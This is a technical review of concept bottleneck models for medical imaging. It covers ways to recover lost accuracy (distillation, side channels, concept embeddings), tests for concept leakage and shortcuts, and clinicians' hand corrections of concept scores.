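In one of their examples, the model diagnosed a skin lesion as melanoma. Irregular dark blotches contributed 5.00, the absence of even brown colouring with regular borders 1.03, a blue-white veil 0.76, and clustered dots and globules 0.75. A fifth concept contributed 0.03, bringing the total to 7.57 if the remaining 68 concepts count as zero. The first three concepts make up 90% of the total and the first four more than 99%, so the count for this diagnosis is four.

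Developers control the number of concepts per decision with a penalty on the label predictor's weights. A stronger penalty sets more weights to zero, which shortens the explanations but lowers accuracy. De Santis and colleagues report results at about five concepts and an average over six settings from 5 to 30. The last column below excludes the five-concept setting from that average.

| Images and measure | Black box | About 5 concepts | 10 to 30 concepts |
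|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, accuracy | 79.4% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Skin lesions, balanced accuracy | 75.4% | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| Birds, accuracy | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| Everyday photographs, accuracy | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.9% |

On skin lesions, longer explanations recovered about half of the lost accuracy. They recovered less of the lost balanced accuracy, which suggests that common lesion types benefited most.

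The doctor now has 10 to 30 findings to read instead of five, and the names of those findings matter less to accuracy. De Santis and colleagues retrained their bird model with random words in place of the concept names. The real concepts gave higher accuracy with three to five concepts per decision, but the random words did about as well from about ten upwards. Much of the accuracy recovered with ten or more concepts therefore probably comes from leakage.

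### Learning from a black-box teacher

Distillation trains one model to imitate another. A label predictor normally learns only from the correct diagnosis, but here it also learns from the probabilities that a black-box "teacher" gives to every diagnosis. These show, for example, which wrong diagnosis was most plausible. If the teacher's logits are 4 for pneumonia, 2 for tuberculosis and 0 for heart failure, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. Developers often divide the logits by a constant called the temperature to make the smaller probabilities count for more. A temperature of 2 gives 67%, 24% and 9%.

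Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned to distillation after fixing a different fault, also found by Schmalwasser and colleagues, that random concepts can work about as well as real ones when both halves of a CBM are linear. They added a non-linear step to the concept predictor, after which irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy on 100 kinds of everyday photograph by about 25 percentage points. The step also lowered accuracy somewhat with sensible concepts.

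Distillation recovered part of the lost accuracy. On the same photographs, it raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, about a third of the way to the 91.3% reached by the teacher, a linear classifier on the image embedding. On photographs of 365 kinds of place, it raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, about an eighth of the way to the teacher's 47.3%. Tapli and colleagues did not test the method on medical images.

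The explanation looks the same as before, and the concept scores don't change, because the concept predictor is trained before distillation begins. However, the teacher uses everything in the embedding, so training a label predictor to imitate it favors using any extra information in the scores. Tapli and colleagues say that their distilled models still need checking for leakage.

A teacher can also help to choose the concepts. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, start with thousands of unnamed visual patterns, which a program has extracted from the embeddings of image patches. Their method, AnyBottle, then builds a short list in five steps:

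1. It trains a black-box teacher on the same frozen encoder.
2. It finds the images on which the current bottleneck differs most from the teacher.
3. Within those images, it looks for patches that influenced the teacher but not the bottleneck, and collects the patterns active there.
4. It adds the pattern that best accounts for the remaining difference, retrains the label predictor and returns to step 2, until further patterns stop helping.
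5. It trains a final label predictor on the true diagnoses, each time hiding all the concepts after a random point in the list. The model can then stop early on an easy image and use more concepts on a hard one.

In the last step, an automated agent proposes a name for each pattern after testing it on images, for example by changing a colour or shape to see whether the pattern still responds.

AnyBottle needed 34 concepts to match its teacher on ten easy categories of photograph, but on seven types of skin lesion it needed 447, and its balanced accuracy was still 2.2 points below the teacher's. Selecting concepts at random instead of with the teacher's guidance gave a list of similar length but left a gap of 11.7 points. Someone would have to check all 447 concept names before a dermatologist could rely on the explanations.

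AnyBottle also copies the mistakes of its teacher model. If a chest X-ray teacher diagnosed collapsed lungs from chest tubes, the procedure would tend to add a pattern for chest tubes. A reviewer could at least find this shortcut on the list and remove it, if the pattern was named correctly. Stammer and colleagues recommend human review for this reason, but did not require it in their experiments.

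### A side channel of unnamed units

A side channel can be a set of unnamed numbers that the network computes from the image and uses alongside the concept scores. Wang and colleagues found that adding one to the post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.859 on 827 images of moles and melanomas, compared with 0.920 for a black box. On breast ultrasound, it raised the AUROC from 0.754 to 0.796. But on the skin images, an ordinary CBM, which learns its concepts from labels, was 85.9% accurate without a side channel, while the post-hoc CBM with one was only 78.6% accurate.

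The effect on the explanation depends on how heavily the model uses the unnamed units. Here are two invented models that give the patient with the cough the same 81% probability of pneumonia:

| | Strict CBM | CBM with a side channel |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| Other findings and bias | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Unnamed units | none | 1.30 |
| Total (logit) | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Probability of pneumonia | 81% | 81% |
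| Probability after setting consolidation to 0 | 41% | 72% |

In the second model, most of the evidence for pneumonia has no name, and a radiologist who rejects the consolidation barely changes the result.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes measuring this dependence by running the model twice on each test image, first normally and then with side-channel values that don't depend on the image, such as values drawn from the training set as a whole. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which both runs give the same answer. If the unnamed units typically contribute −0.40, the second run for this patient gives a total of −0.25 and a probability of 44%. The answer changes from pneumonia to no pneumonia, so this patient lowers the score.

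The score needs a reasonably large test set. With 1,000 images, the formula Debot and Marra use gives a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, although their example gives 2 points. The score can also mislead for rare diseases, because if both runs answer "no" for nearly everyone, they agree nearly all the time. A developer should therefore also calculate the score separately for patients with the disease.

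Debot and Marra tested several side-channel designs on photographs of celebrities and on pairs of handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on their side channels, even when the concepts contained everything needed for the task. They then added a training penalty for any difference between the two runs. A linear model that judged whether a celebrity looked young was 84.75% accurate with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also shifted the model's largest weights from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair and made corrections by hand more effective, so the side channel had been replacing the concepts far more than adding to them.

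In the digit task, models had to add two numbers, with the digits as concepts. Linear models were accurate only if they relied on the side channel, because a weighted sum can't express the necessary combinations of concepts. Models that used a neural network to predict the label could be accurate without the side channel. If a diagnosis depends on such combinations of findings, a decision tree may recover the lost accuracy without any unnamed units.

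### New concepts learned alongside the known ones

Wang and colleagues add a few learned concepts to the list supplied by radiologists or dermatologists. The model represents each named concept by a text embedding of its name. It represents each new concept by a vector learned during training, with a penalty that pushes this vector away from those of the named concepts and the other new ones. The new concepts have no labels, so the model learns them only from the diagnoses.

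With the seven known concepts alone, the AUROC on the mole and melanoma images was 0.909. It rose to 0.918 with one new concept and 0.940 with two, then fell to 0.922 with three and was 0.931 with five. The black-box model scored 0.920, with a standard deviation of 0.025. Since the AUROC didn't rise steadily, part of the peak at two may be chance. On breast ultrasound, two new concepts raised the AUROC from 0.878 to 0.885, far less than the standard deviation of 0.059.

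The dermatologist sees the new concepts as "C1" and "C2", with scores but no description. They form a small side channel, but Debot and Marra point out that even a single unnamed unit can encode the entire answer, in which case the model can predict without using any named concept. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because it only requires the new concepts to differ from the known ones.

A developer could still use such concepts to find gaps in the list. Dermatologists could look at the images with the highest C1 scores and try to name a feature they share. If other dermatologists can recognise that feature in new images, the developer can add it to the list as an ordinary concept, with its own labels.

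### Concept embeddings

A single number such as "consolidation 0.9" can't record how dense the consolidation is or where it lies. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero, 2022) replaced the number with a vector and reported accuracy at least as high as that of standard networks without concepts.

For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's score. If one patient's "present" vector for consolidation is (2, 1) and the "absent" vector is (0, −1), a score of 0.9 gives 0.9 × (2, 1) + 0.1 × (0, −1) = (1.8, 0.8). A second patient has the same score and "absent" vector but a "present" vector of (1, 3), so the mixture is (0.9, 2.6). A neural network then makes the diagnosis from the mixed vectors of all the concepts.

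The doctor sees "consolidation 0.9" for both patients, but the label predictor receives a different vector for each and may reach different diagnoses. Debot and Marra therefore class the vectors as a side channel. The doctor can't tell whether the extra numbers in them describe the consolidation or something unrelated that helps to predict pneumonia.

Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero found that correcting concepts by hand improved accuracy more than it did in standard CBMs. If the radiologist sets consolidation to 0, the label predictor receives the "absent" vector. But that vector also comes from the image and can still carry evidence for pneumonia outside the named concepts. A strong response to corrections therefore shows that the model uses its concepts, but does not rule out that it also uses much other information from the image.

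### Med-MICN and its added image features

Hu, Lai and colleagues describe Med-MICN in *Towards Multi-dimensional Explanation Alignment for Medical Classification*. The system shows concept scores, a heatmap and a logical rule to the doctor. GPT-4V proposes the concepts, and a medical vision-language model labels the images. A rule might be "Covid-19 if there are ground-glass opacities and no lobar consolidation", meaning hazy patches in the lung without a whole lobe filled in.

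The rule makes its own prediction, but Med-MICN reports the diagnosis from a separate network, which receives the concept features joined to the original image features. Training rewards both outputs for matching the true diagnosis, so they will often agree, but nothing forces them to. The doctor could read a correct rule beside a diagnosis that the system reached in another way.

Hu and colleagues added their method to three image encoders and tested each on four medical datasets. Accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.9 to 6.9 points. On chest X-rays with the ResNet-50 encoder, it rose from 75.6% to 78.4%. The same design reached only 68.6% without the training terms for concepts and rules, so learning to predict the concepts helped the encoder. The higher accuracy doesn't establish that a given diagnosis depended on the concepts shown with it.

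The paper suggests that doctors could fix a wrong diagnosis by correcting the concepts, but its main experiments don't test this. A correction could change the concept features at most, and the diagnosis would still depend on the unchanged image features.

### Two outputs from one encoder

In a parallel-head design, one output layer, or head, computes the concept scores from the image embedding, and a second head computes the diagnosis from the same embedding, so the diagnosis doesn't use the concepts. MedCBR and the multitask knee model of Koh and colleagues work this way.

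The accuracy loss can disappear because the model predicts the diagnosis from the image as a black box would, and because the concept labels give the shared encoder more to learn from.

The diagnosis may not depend on the concepts, though the doctor will naturally read them as its reasons. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers. The first responds to white patches in the lung, and the second to a label that portable X-ray machines print on the film. Hospitals use these machines for patients too ill to stand, so in the training data the label often accompanies pneumonia. The concept head could use only the first number and the diagnosis head only the second. For a very ill patient with pneumonia, the screen would show "consolidation 0.9" and "pneumonia 81%". Both are correct, but the 81% came from the printed label. If the same patient had clear lungs, the consolidation score would fall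 but the pneumonia score would stay at 81%.

Real heads usually share more of the embedding than this, so the concept scores and the diagnosis tend to change together. But a reader can't tell from the concept scores how much the heads share. Setting the consolidation score to 0 doesn't change the diagnosis, because the diagnosis isn't computed from the concept scores. The list of findings is therefore not a faithful explanation of the diagnosis, even when every finding is correct.

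Parallel outputs are still useful as a cross-check. If the model predicts pneumonia but detects nothing wrong in the lungs, a radiologist should take a closer look. The screen should show the two as separate results, such as "pneumonia, 81%" and "findings also detected", and avoid the word "because".

### Choosing a remedy

Before adding a side channel that bypasses the concepts, a developer should check whether the concept list lacks an important finding or the label predictor is too simple to combine the findings it has. Fixing either problem can raise accuracy within a strict CBM. If a side channel is still necessary, the developer should report accuracy with and without it, along with the Sidechannel Independence Score.

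| Remedy | Reported gain | Does the diagnosis pass only through named concepts? | Does correction by hand still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concepts per decision (De Santis and colleagues) | Skin lesions: 72.8% to about 76.1% | Yes, but the names matter less as the number grows | Yes, with more scores to check |
| Distillation (Tapli and colleagues) | Everyday photographs: 82.3% to 85.5% | Yes, though leakage is untested | Yes in principle |
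| AnyBottle (Stammer and colleagues) | Skin lesions: 2.2 points below the teacher, against 11.7 with random selection | Only after people have checked the names | Yes in principle |
| Side channel (Wang and colleagues' test) | Moles and melanomas: AUROC 0.813 to 0.859 | No | Partly, and less the more the model uses the unnamed units |
| Newly learned concepts (Wang and colleagues) | Moles and melanomas: AUROC 0.909 to 0.940 | No | Partly, for the named concepts only |
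| Concept embeddings (Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero) | Accuracy equal to or above standard networks | No | Yes, but unnamed evidence remains |
| Med-MICN (Hu and colleagues) | 0.9 to 6.9 points over the plain encoder | No | Untested, and partly at best |
| Parallel heads | Can remove the whole loss | No, the diagnosis bypasses them entirely | No |

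## Testing whether the concepts mean what their names say

A strict CBM has no side channel, so its diagnosis depends only on the named concept scores. Those scores can still leak information unrelated to their names, and measuring the model's accuracy does not detect this leakage.

### How a score leaks

Suppose a CBM has only one concept, "old rib fracture", which is irrelevant to pneumonia. During joint training, the concept predictor has learned to output 0.51 for patients with pneumonia and 0.49 for everyone else. The label predictor multiplies the score by 200 and subtracts 100, which gives 2 for patients with pneumonia and −2 for everyone else. These totals correspond to pneumonia probabilities of 88% and 12%. The difference of 0.02 between the concept scores therefore decides the diagnosis, even though a doctor would read both scores as "can't tell whether there is an old fracture".

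Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much A reveals about B. One bit settles a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's score and Y the diagnosis, a score leaks information about the diagnosis when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y).

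If half the patients in the example have pneumonia, the true fracture status gives 0 bits of information about pneumonia, while the fracture score gives 1 bit. A score can also leak information about another concept. For example, the effusion score might contain more information about heart size than the true effusion status does.

Graded scores make these quantities hard to measure exactly, so researchers estimate them. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) compares estimates with known amounts, using artificial data in which the researchers control how much extra information leaks.

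According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage arises when the concepts don't fully determine the diagnosis, which is usual in practice. Training then rewards the model for passing on information about the diagnosis that the concepts lack.

### The early demonstrations

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed the effect with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the concepts were "4" and "5". The dataset contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no" and could not help separate odd from even. Graded scores still predicted the answer better than yes/no values did. A score of 0.03 for "4" instead of 0.01 might mean, for example, that the digit looks like a 9.

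*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) applied the same idea to artificial images whose concepts were designed to be uninformative. A model that used graded concept scores was highly accurate, but rounding the scores to yes or no lowered its accuracy to about 50%, the rate for guessing.

The clearest early evidence from patients comes from the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on these X-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time. A single finding should predict the arthritis grade poorly, and when they supplied its true value, typical errors were between 0.59 and 0.80 grades. Jointly trained one-concept models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten concepts, so their scores must have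 contained much more information than the findings they were named after. Independently trained one-concept models had errors between 0.58 and 0.79, close to those from the true values.

These joint models used λ = 1, the setting at which the ten-concept model's scores had looked nearly as accurate as those from the other training methods. Ordinary concept accuracy can therefore miss leakage. But leakage can help a one-concept model more than a ten-concept model, so the ten-concept model may leak less.

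### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped design concept embeddings, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because real concept lists are almost always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales can either lose accuracy or pass on the missing information some other way. On bird photographs, shortening the concept list hurt independently trained CBMs, which leak little, more than other CBMs.

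Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when people correct its concepts. To encourage this, the paper proposes also training the model to diagnose correctly after every concept score has been replaced with its true value. In response to the objection that leakage makes explanations incomplete, the paper points out that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. It accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, but attributes this risk to neural networks in general.

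The argument is persuasive about accuracy, but less persuasive about the explanation a doctor reads. The model for the patient with tuberculosis has no concept for a cavity. If it encodes the cavity by slightly changing the consolidation score, the diagnosis improves, but the doctor still sees only "consolidation" as the reason. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign, but want developers to find out where the extra information comes from before attributing the accuracy to the concepts.

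### Recall for each concept

The tests below run roughly from least to most demanding. Much of the evidence for them comes from photographs of birds. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020 and found that 72 used the CUB bird photographs, seven used the CheXpert chest X-rays and six used the knee X-rays.

A developer should first calculate recall for every concept and compare it with the concept's base rate, meaning how common it is. One overall accuracy figure is not enough. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán, 2026) describes a CBM that grades pain from photographs of sheep's faces, using eight states of the ears, eyes and nose. The model identified the correct state 80.1% of the time, but always choosing the most common state for each body part would have been right 86.9%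 of the time, because most of the sheep were not in pain.

| State | Share of labels for that body part | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ear flat (relaxed) | 87.0% | 97.5% |
| Ear rotated | 9.1% | 52.5% |
| Ear flipped | 3.9% | 32.4% |
| Eye open (relaxed) | 85.8% | 97.5% |
| Eye partly closed | 14.2% | 58.7% |
| Nose in a shallow U (relaxed) | 89.2% | 24.3% |
| Nose in a shallow V | 10.5% | 37.1% |
| Nose in an extended V | 0.3% (one case) | 0% |

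Guessing each state at the rate it occurs would give a recall equal to that rate. The model's recall for four signs of pain was 3.5 to 8.3 times this baseline, so it had learned something useful that the overall figure did not show. But it still missed 41% to 68% of cases, depending on the sign, and its nose scores were nearly worthless.

Recall should be read alongside precision, because a model can raise its recall for a sign by reporting it too often. In 12 test images that Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán examined closely, the model reported an extended V, the sign of severe pain, for six of the 11 noses. Annotators had labelled all six as relaxed. The label predictor treated the extended V as evidence that the sheep was pain-free, so the extended-V score probably tracked some other feature common in pain-free sheep.

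How well the model graded pain did not indicate whether its concepts were right. When Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán retrained the model without concept labels, concept accuracy fell from 80.1% to 10.9%, but agreement with the true pain grades (Cohen's kappa) was 0.528, compared with 0.524 before. When they instead removed a step that mixes information from the eyes, ears and nose, concept accuracy rose to 91.1% and kappa fell to 0.446. The mixing had helped the model grade pain, but it had also made each eye score depend partly on the rest of the face. The study had only 484 graded images, 24 of them showing severe pain, so the exact figures are uncertain.

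Results for patients also vary with the finding and the dataset. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several CBM designs. The highest average F1 score was 63% for seven features of skin lesions and 39% for 14 findings on chest X-rays.

### Accurate answers from imprecise concepts

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, a study first released in January 2026, propose a single measure that penalises a model for naming the wrong concepts. It combines three numbers between 0 and 1: accuracy on the final task (A), the precision of the concepts the model marks as active (P), and sparsity (S), the share of concepts it leaves inactive. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

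Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A).

A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest component, so high accuracy can't make up for poor precision.

On CUB, the most accurate model took its concept scores from CLIP. It identified 83.2% of the birds. It marked about 51 of the 312 concepts as active in each photograph, but only about eight of those were correct, a concept precision of 0.153. The two birds the paper shows in detail have 28 and 30 true concepts, so choosing concepts at random would give a precision of about 0.1. A model trained on human concept labels identified only 77.5% of the birds, but it marked about 11 concepts per photograph, with a precision of 0.538. Its Clarity was 0.72, compared with 0.33 for the more accurate model.

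The usual measure is the share of all yes/no concept values that are correct, and it can hide this difference. Two other models scored 88.2% and 89.6% on this measure, but their precision was 0.175 and 0.474. Most concepts are absent from any one photograph, so a model gets most values right by leaving most concepts inactive.

Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people lists of active concepts and asked them to judge whether the model had identified each image correctly. People trusted models with higher Clarity more (r = 0.97). Precision alone correlated with trust almost as strongly (r = 0.94), while accuracy had no reliable relationship with it. These correlations are based on averages for a small number of models, and none of the images were medical.

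Low precision is good evidence that the concept names are wrong. High precision doesn't rule out leakage, because a model can mark the right findings as present while its exact scores carry extra information. Measuring clarity also requires reliable concept labels for each image, which many medical datasets lack.

### Shuffled concepts

A developer can next make the concepts meaningless and see whether the model still works. One way is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that an X-ray with consolidation may receive the labels of one without it, and then retrain the whole model. If the diagnosis depends on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing.

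*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind on two sets of everyday photographs. Accuracy fell to about chance for a CBM with yes/no concepts and for the paper's own design, but a label-free CBM remained almost as accurate as before. Replacing the normal models' scores with the true concept values made the yes/no CBM more accurate and the label-free CBM much less accurate, because the label-free CBM's label predictor had learned to use something in the scores other than the concepts.

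This agrees with the earlier findings that random words and random vectors can replace real concepts once a model has enough of them. Those findings also come from photographs of birds and other subjects, but the test would work equally well on X-rays. It needs only one extra training run, and it should use the same number of concepts as the real model because each additional score gives the label predictor another input.

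If a model fails the shuffling test, its accuracy isn't evidence that its concepts are meaningful. Passing doesn't show that any particular concept is right, however. If 15 of 17 concepts were sound and the other two had swapped names, shuffling would still ruin the model's accuracy, and the developer might conclude that all 17 were sound.

### Rounding the scores

Rounding every score to yes or no removes the small differences in which information can hide. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the diagnosis that graded scores add to yes/no values:

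I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here y is the diagnosis, c the yes/no concepts, ĉ the graded scores, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose the fracture scores are 0.11 for patients with pneumonia and 0.09 for the others. Both scores round to "no", so the yes/no concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the diagnosis if half the patients have pneumonia. The graded scores leave none, so the leakage is 1 bit.

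If the concept scores 0.51 for every patient with pneumonia and 0.49 for everyone else, rounding turns those scores into "yes" and "no". The rounded concept still leaks the diagnosis, but it is now clearly wrong for many patients, and the recall and precision tests would detect those errors.

In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed CBMs that use only rounded scores. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that such models can still leak information, for example through irrelevant concepts, as does *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). Seventeen yes/no concepts allow 131,072 combinations, far more than a model needs to encode a handful of diagnoses.

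In an audit of CUB models released in October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues measured how much information about the species is lost when a model's displayed scores are rounded. They trained simple classifiers to identify the species from these scores, before and after rounding, and compared the results with the model's own accuracy. They tested a standard, jointly trained CBM and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score.

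| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | From graded scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | Each photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embeddings | Each photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Standard CBM | Each species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embeddings | Each species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |

The drop from the model's own accuracy to the accuracy obtained from the graded scores estimates how much the model relies on information that the scores don't show. The drop was 15.3 points for concept embeddings trained on labels for each photograph. A classifier that used the embedding vectors recovered all of it, so the vectors contained the missing information. The smaller drops for the standard CBM are harder to interpret, because its label predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, unlike the new classifier.

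Rounding lowered the standard CBM's accuracy by only 5.1 points with labels for each photograph and 0.6 points with labels for each species. With rounded scores, it still identified 52.1% of the birds, well above the 37.5% possible with the annotators' own records. Annotation errors may explain some of the difference, but if a model's yes/no answers reveal more about the species than the true answers do, the model is probably recognising the species by other means.

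If accuracy falls sharply when the developer rounds the concept scores to yes or no, the model relied on the exact scores. That isn't always a fault, since a higher score may reflect a denser consolidation. If accuracy doesn't fall, the developer has ruled out leakage through small differences in the scores, but not through wrong yes/no answers.

### Hiding the finding

A score can agree with its label and still depend on the wrong part of the image. To test this, a developer hides the area where the finding lies and recomputes the scores. For the patient with the cough, blurring the white patch in the lower right lung should greatly reduce the consolidation score of 0.9, while blurring an area of the same size elsewhere should hardly change it. The second test is essential because any blurring makes an X-ray look unusual and may change the scores.

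Saralajew and colleagues tested this by blurring the body parts of birds in images. In the model with concept embeddings, blurring the relevant part lowered its concept score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and someone looking at the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

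They also built a model in which each concept score could depend on only a small patch of the photograph, 33 pixels wide. Its scores reacted much more strongly to blurring, but a simple classifier could identify the species of only 43% of the birds from them, compared with 72% when the network could use the whole photograph. Much of the usual accuracy on CUB therefore comes from outside the part that a concept describes. Smaller patches weren't a solution, because concept accuracy fell to 76% when they were nine pixels wide.

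Even the 33-pixel model often scored concepts from the wrong part of the image. When it was trained on species-level labels, the highest-scoring patch was close to the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. It was scoring wings and tails from the head, which is the best clue to the species. Training on labels for each photograph changed the figures to 59% and 46%, but the tail and legs remained at 8% and 4%. A chest X-ray model could make a similar mistake by scoring "pleural effusion" from an enlarged heart.

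Heatmaps are a weaker version of this test. Margeloiu and colleagues found that maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, but acknowledged that heatmap methods might be unsuitable for CBMs.

In May 2026, Fang and colleagues proposed a way to locate concepts by changing the image instead of hiding part of it. Their system, GenCBM, works in five steps:

1. An encoder turns the skin photograph or chest X-ray into a set of numbers from which an image generator can redraw it.
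2. A linear concept predictor scores the findings from those numbers.
3. To locate a finding, the system shifts the numbers in the direction that raises or lowers its score, in a series of small to large steps, and redraws the image each time.
4. It subtracts the original redrawn image from each new one and keeps roughly the 5% of pixels that changed most.
5. It highlights the pixels that recur in at least five of these comparisons.

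If raising the "effusion" score brightens the base of the lung, the score is probably related to an effusion, but if it adds a chest tube to the image, the score relies on a shortcut. The method doesn't require doctors to draw outlines, and the average F1 scores for its concepts matched the best of the other designs.

The evidence that GenCBM highlights the right areas is weak. Fang and colleagues show example images in which its highlighted areas look more specific than those of other methods, but they don't report how often the areas are correct. They could have measured this on the skin dataset, which includes regions marked by dermatologists. The generator may also change features that merely tend to occur with the finding, and it can't show details that were lost when it redrew the image.

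Wu and colleagues instead compared concept scores with the size of the abnormality that annotators had outlined on CT scans from 283 patients. The correlation was 0.58 for consolidation and 0.52 for thickening of the walls between sections of the lung, but only 0.17 for lung nodules. A score that rises with the size of a finding is more likely to be measuring it, but patients with large consolidations also tend to be sicker and have more tubes and scans, so the correlation could have another cause. A weak correlation is harder to interpret, because a score for whether a nodule is present need not rise with the nodule's size.

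### Checking for shortcuts

A concept score can also depend on a hospital's markings or on signs of treatment. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which Covid-19 detectors for chest X-rays relied on such features instead of lung disease, and another in which models could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, with AUROCs from 0.91 to 0.99. If an image encoder can detect these features, any concept score computed from its embedding could depend on them.

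The simplest test is to cover the label that portable X-ray machines print on the film, then paste the same label onto other X-rays. If adding the label to an X-ray of a healthy lung raises its consolidation score from 0.1 to 0.4, the score partly measures the label. A developer can also train a classifier to guess the hospital from the concept scores, using only patients with the same recorded findings. If it succeeds, the scores probably contain information about the hospital, although differences between hospitals in how severe the findings are could have the same effect.

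These tests find only the shortcuts that someone thought to look for. The August 2026 study by Wu and colleagues shows how a long list of observations can reveal others. For each of 221 conditions, they ranked the observations by how closely each one's direction in the text embedding matched the direction of the trained classifier's weights, averaged over 20 training runs.

The phrase about calcium in the arteries ranked first for 20 conditions, and one about widened bile ducts ranked first for 15, including dependence on a ventilator. Osteoporosis and major depression shared 14 of their 25 highest-ranked observations. For cancer that had spread, the top observations described drains, stents and earlier surgery, which are signs of treatment. Conditions that were predicted accurately had the same problem. For 26 of the 71 conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.75, most of the top 25 observations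 were about calcium or hardened arteries. For some diseases the evidence was sound. For example, all ten leading observations for pneumonia were directly or closely related to it.

Restricting the data to suitable observations left the 86 classifiers with a median of 1,744 observations out of 376,194. Performance rose for 55 conditions and fell for 31. The AUROC for one type of bacterial pneumonia rose from 0.744 to 0.794, while the AUROC for heart failure stayed at about 0.79.

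These results from patient data describe the classifiers as a whole. A high-ranking observation may not be visible in a given scan, and it may represent a group of similar phrases. Wu and colleagues state that their study doesn't show that a shortcut was used or removed in any individual patient. To show that, a developer would have to confirm that the observation is present in the patient's scan, remove or alter the suspected shortcut, and check whether the prediction changes.

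## Letting clinicians correct the concepts, and testing whether it helps them

A clinician who disagrees with one of a CBM's concept scores can change it and see a new diagnosis. For the patient with the cough, the model scored consolidation 0.9, pleural effusion 0.2 and air bronchogram 0.7, and the probability of pneumonia was 81%. The radiologist decides that the white patch on the X-ray is only overlapping tissue and sets consolidation to 0, which lowers the probability to 41%, as calculated earlier. Only the label predictor has to run again, so the new answer appears immediately.

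### Why a correction can go wrong

The air bronchogram score is still 0.7 after this correction, although without a consolidation there is probably no air bronchogram either. Setting both scores to 0 would lower the probability to 20%, but with an ordinary CBM the radiologist has to make the second change too. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) lists several designs that pass a correction on to related concepts, for example by modelling how the concepts occur together.

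Correcting a score may also change the diagnosis in a way that the score's name doesn't suggest, especially after joint training. In the earlier example of leakage, the diagnosis depended on whether the "old rib fracture" score was 0.51 or 0.49. A radiologist who sees no fracture would correctly enter 0, which would lower the total to −100 and the probability of pneumonia to nearly zero, even if the patient has it.

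If a model passes logits to the label predictor, a corrected concept needs a finite substitute value, because certainty corresponds to an infinite logit. For their bird models, Koh and colleagues represented "present" with the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training set, and "absent" with the 5th. Corrections helped these models less than they helped the independently trained one, which takes zeros and ones.

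Finally, the clinician may be wrong. If the white patch was a consolidation after all, the correction makes a correct diagnosis wrong.

### Corrections with the true label

In a 2020 test on knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concept values with the recorded ones, one at a time, in a fixed order chosen using validation images. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

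Before any correction, the independently trained model had the largest error of the three CBMs (0.435 grades, compared with 0.418 for the other two). After all ten corrections it had the smallest, because its label predictor had learned from true concept values. Corrections also helped less when the label predictor was a weighted sum instead of a small neural network, although the two versions had started out about equally accurate. This is a drawback for anyone who prefers a weighted sum because doctors can follow it. Developers therefore have to test how a model responds to corrections as well as its ordinary accuracy.

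Newer medical experiments show that the order of corrections can determine whether they help. *TRACE* (2026) describes a CBM that uses successive scans to assess how a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, is responding to treatment. The researchers divided the patients into five test groups, corrected up to eight concepts, and tracked the F1 score averaged over the four possible answers. In the two groups with the lowest initial scores, 0.359 and 0.388, correcting concepts in a ranked order added 14 and 26 percentage points. In the group with the highest initial score, 0.696, the score stopped improving after two corrections.

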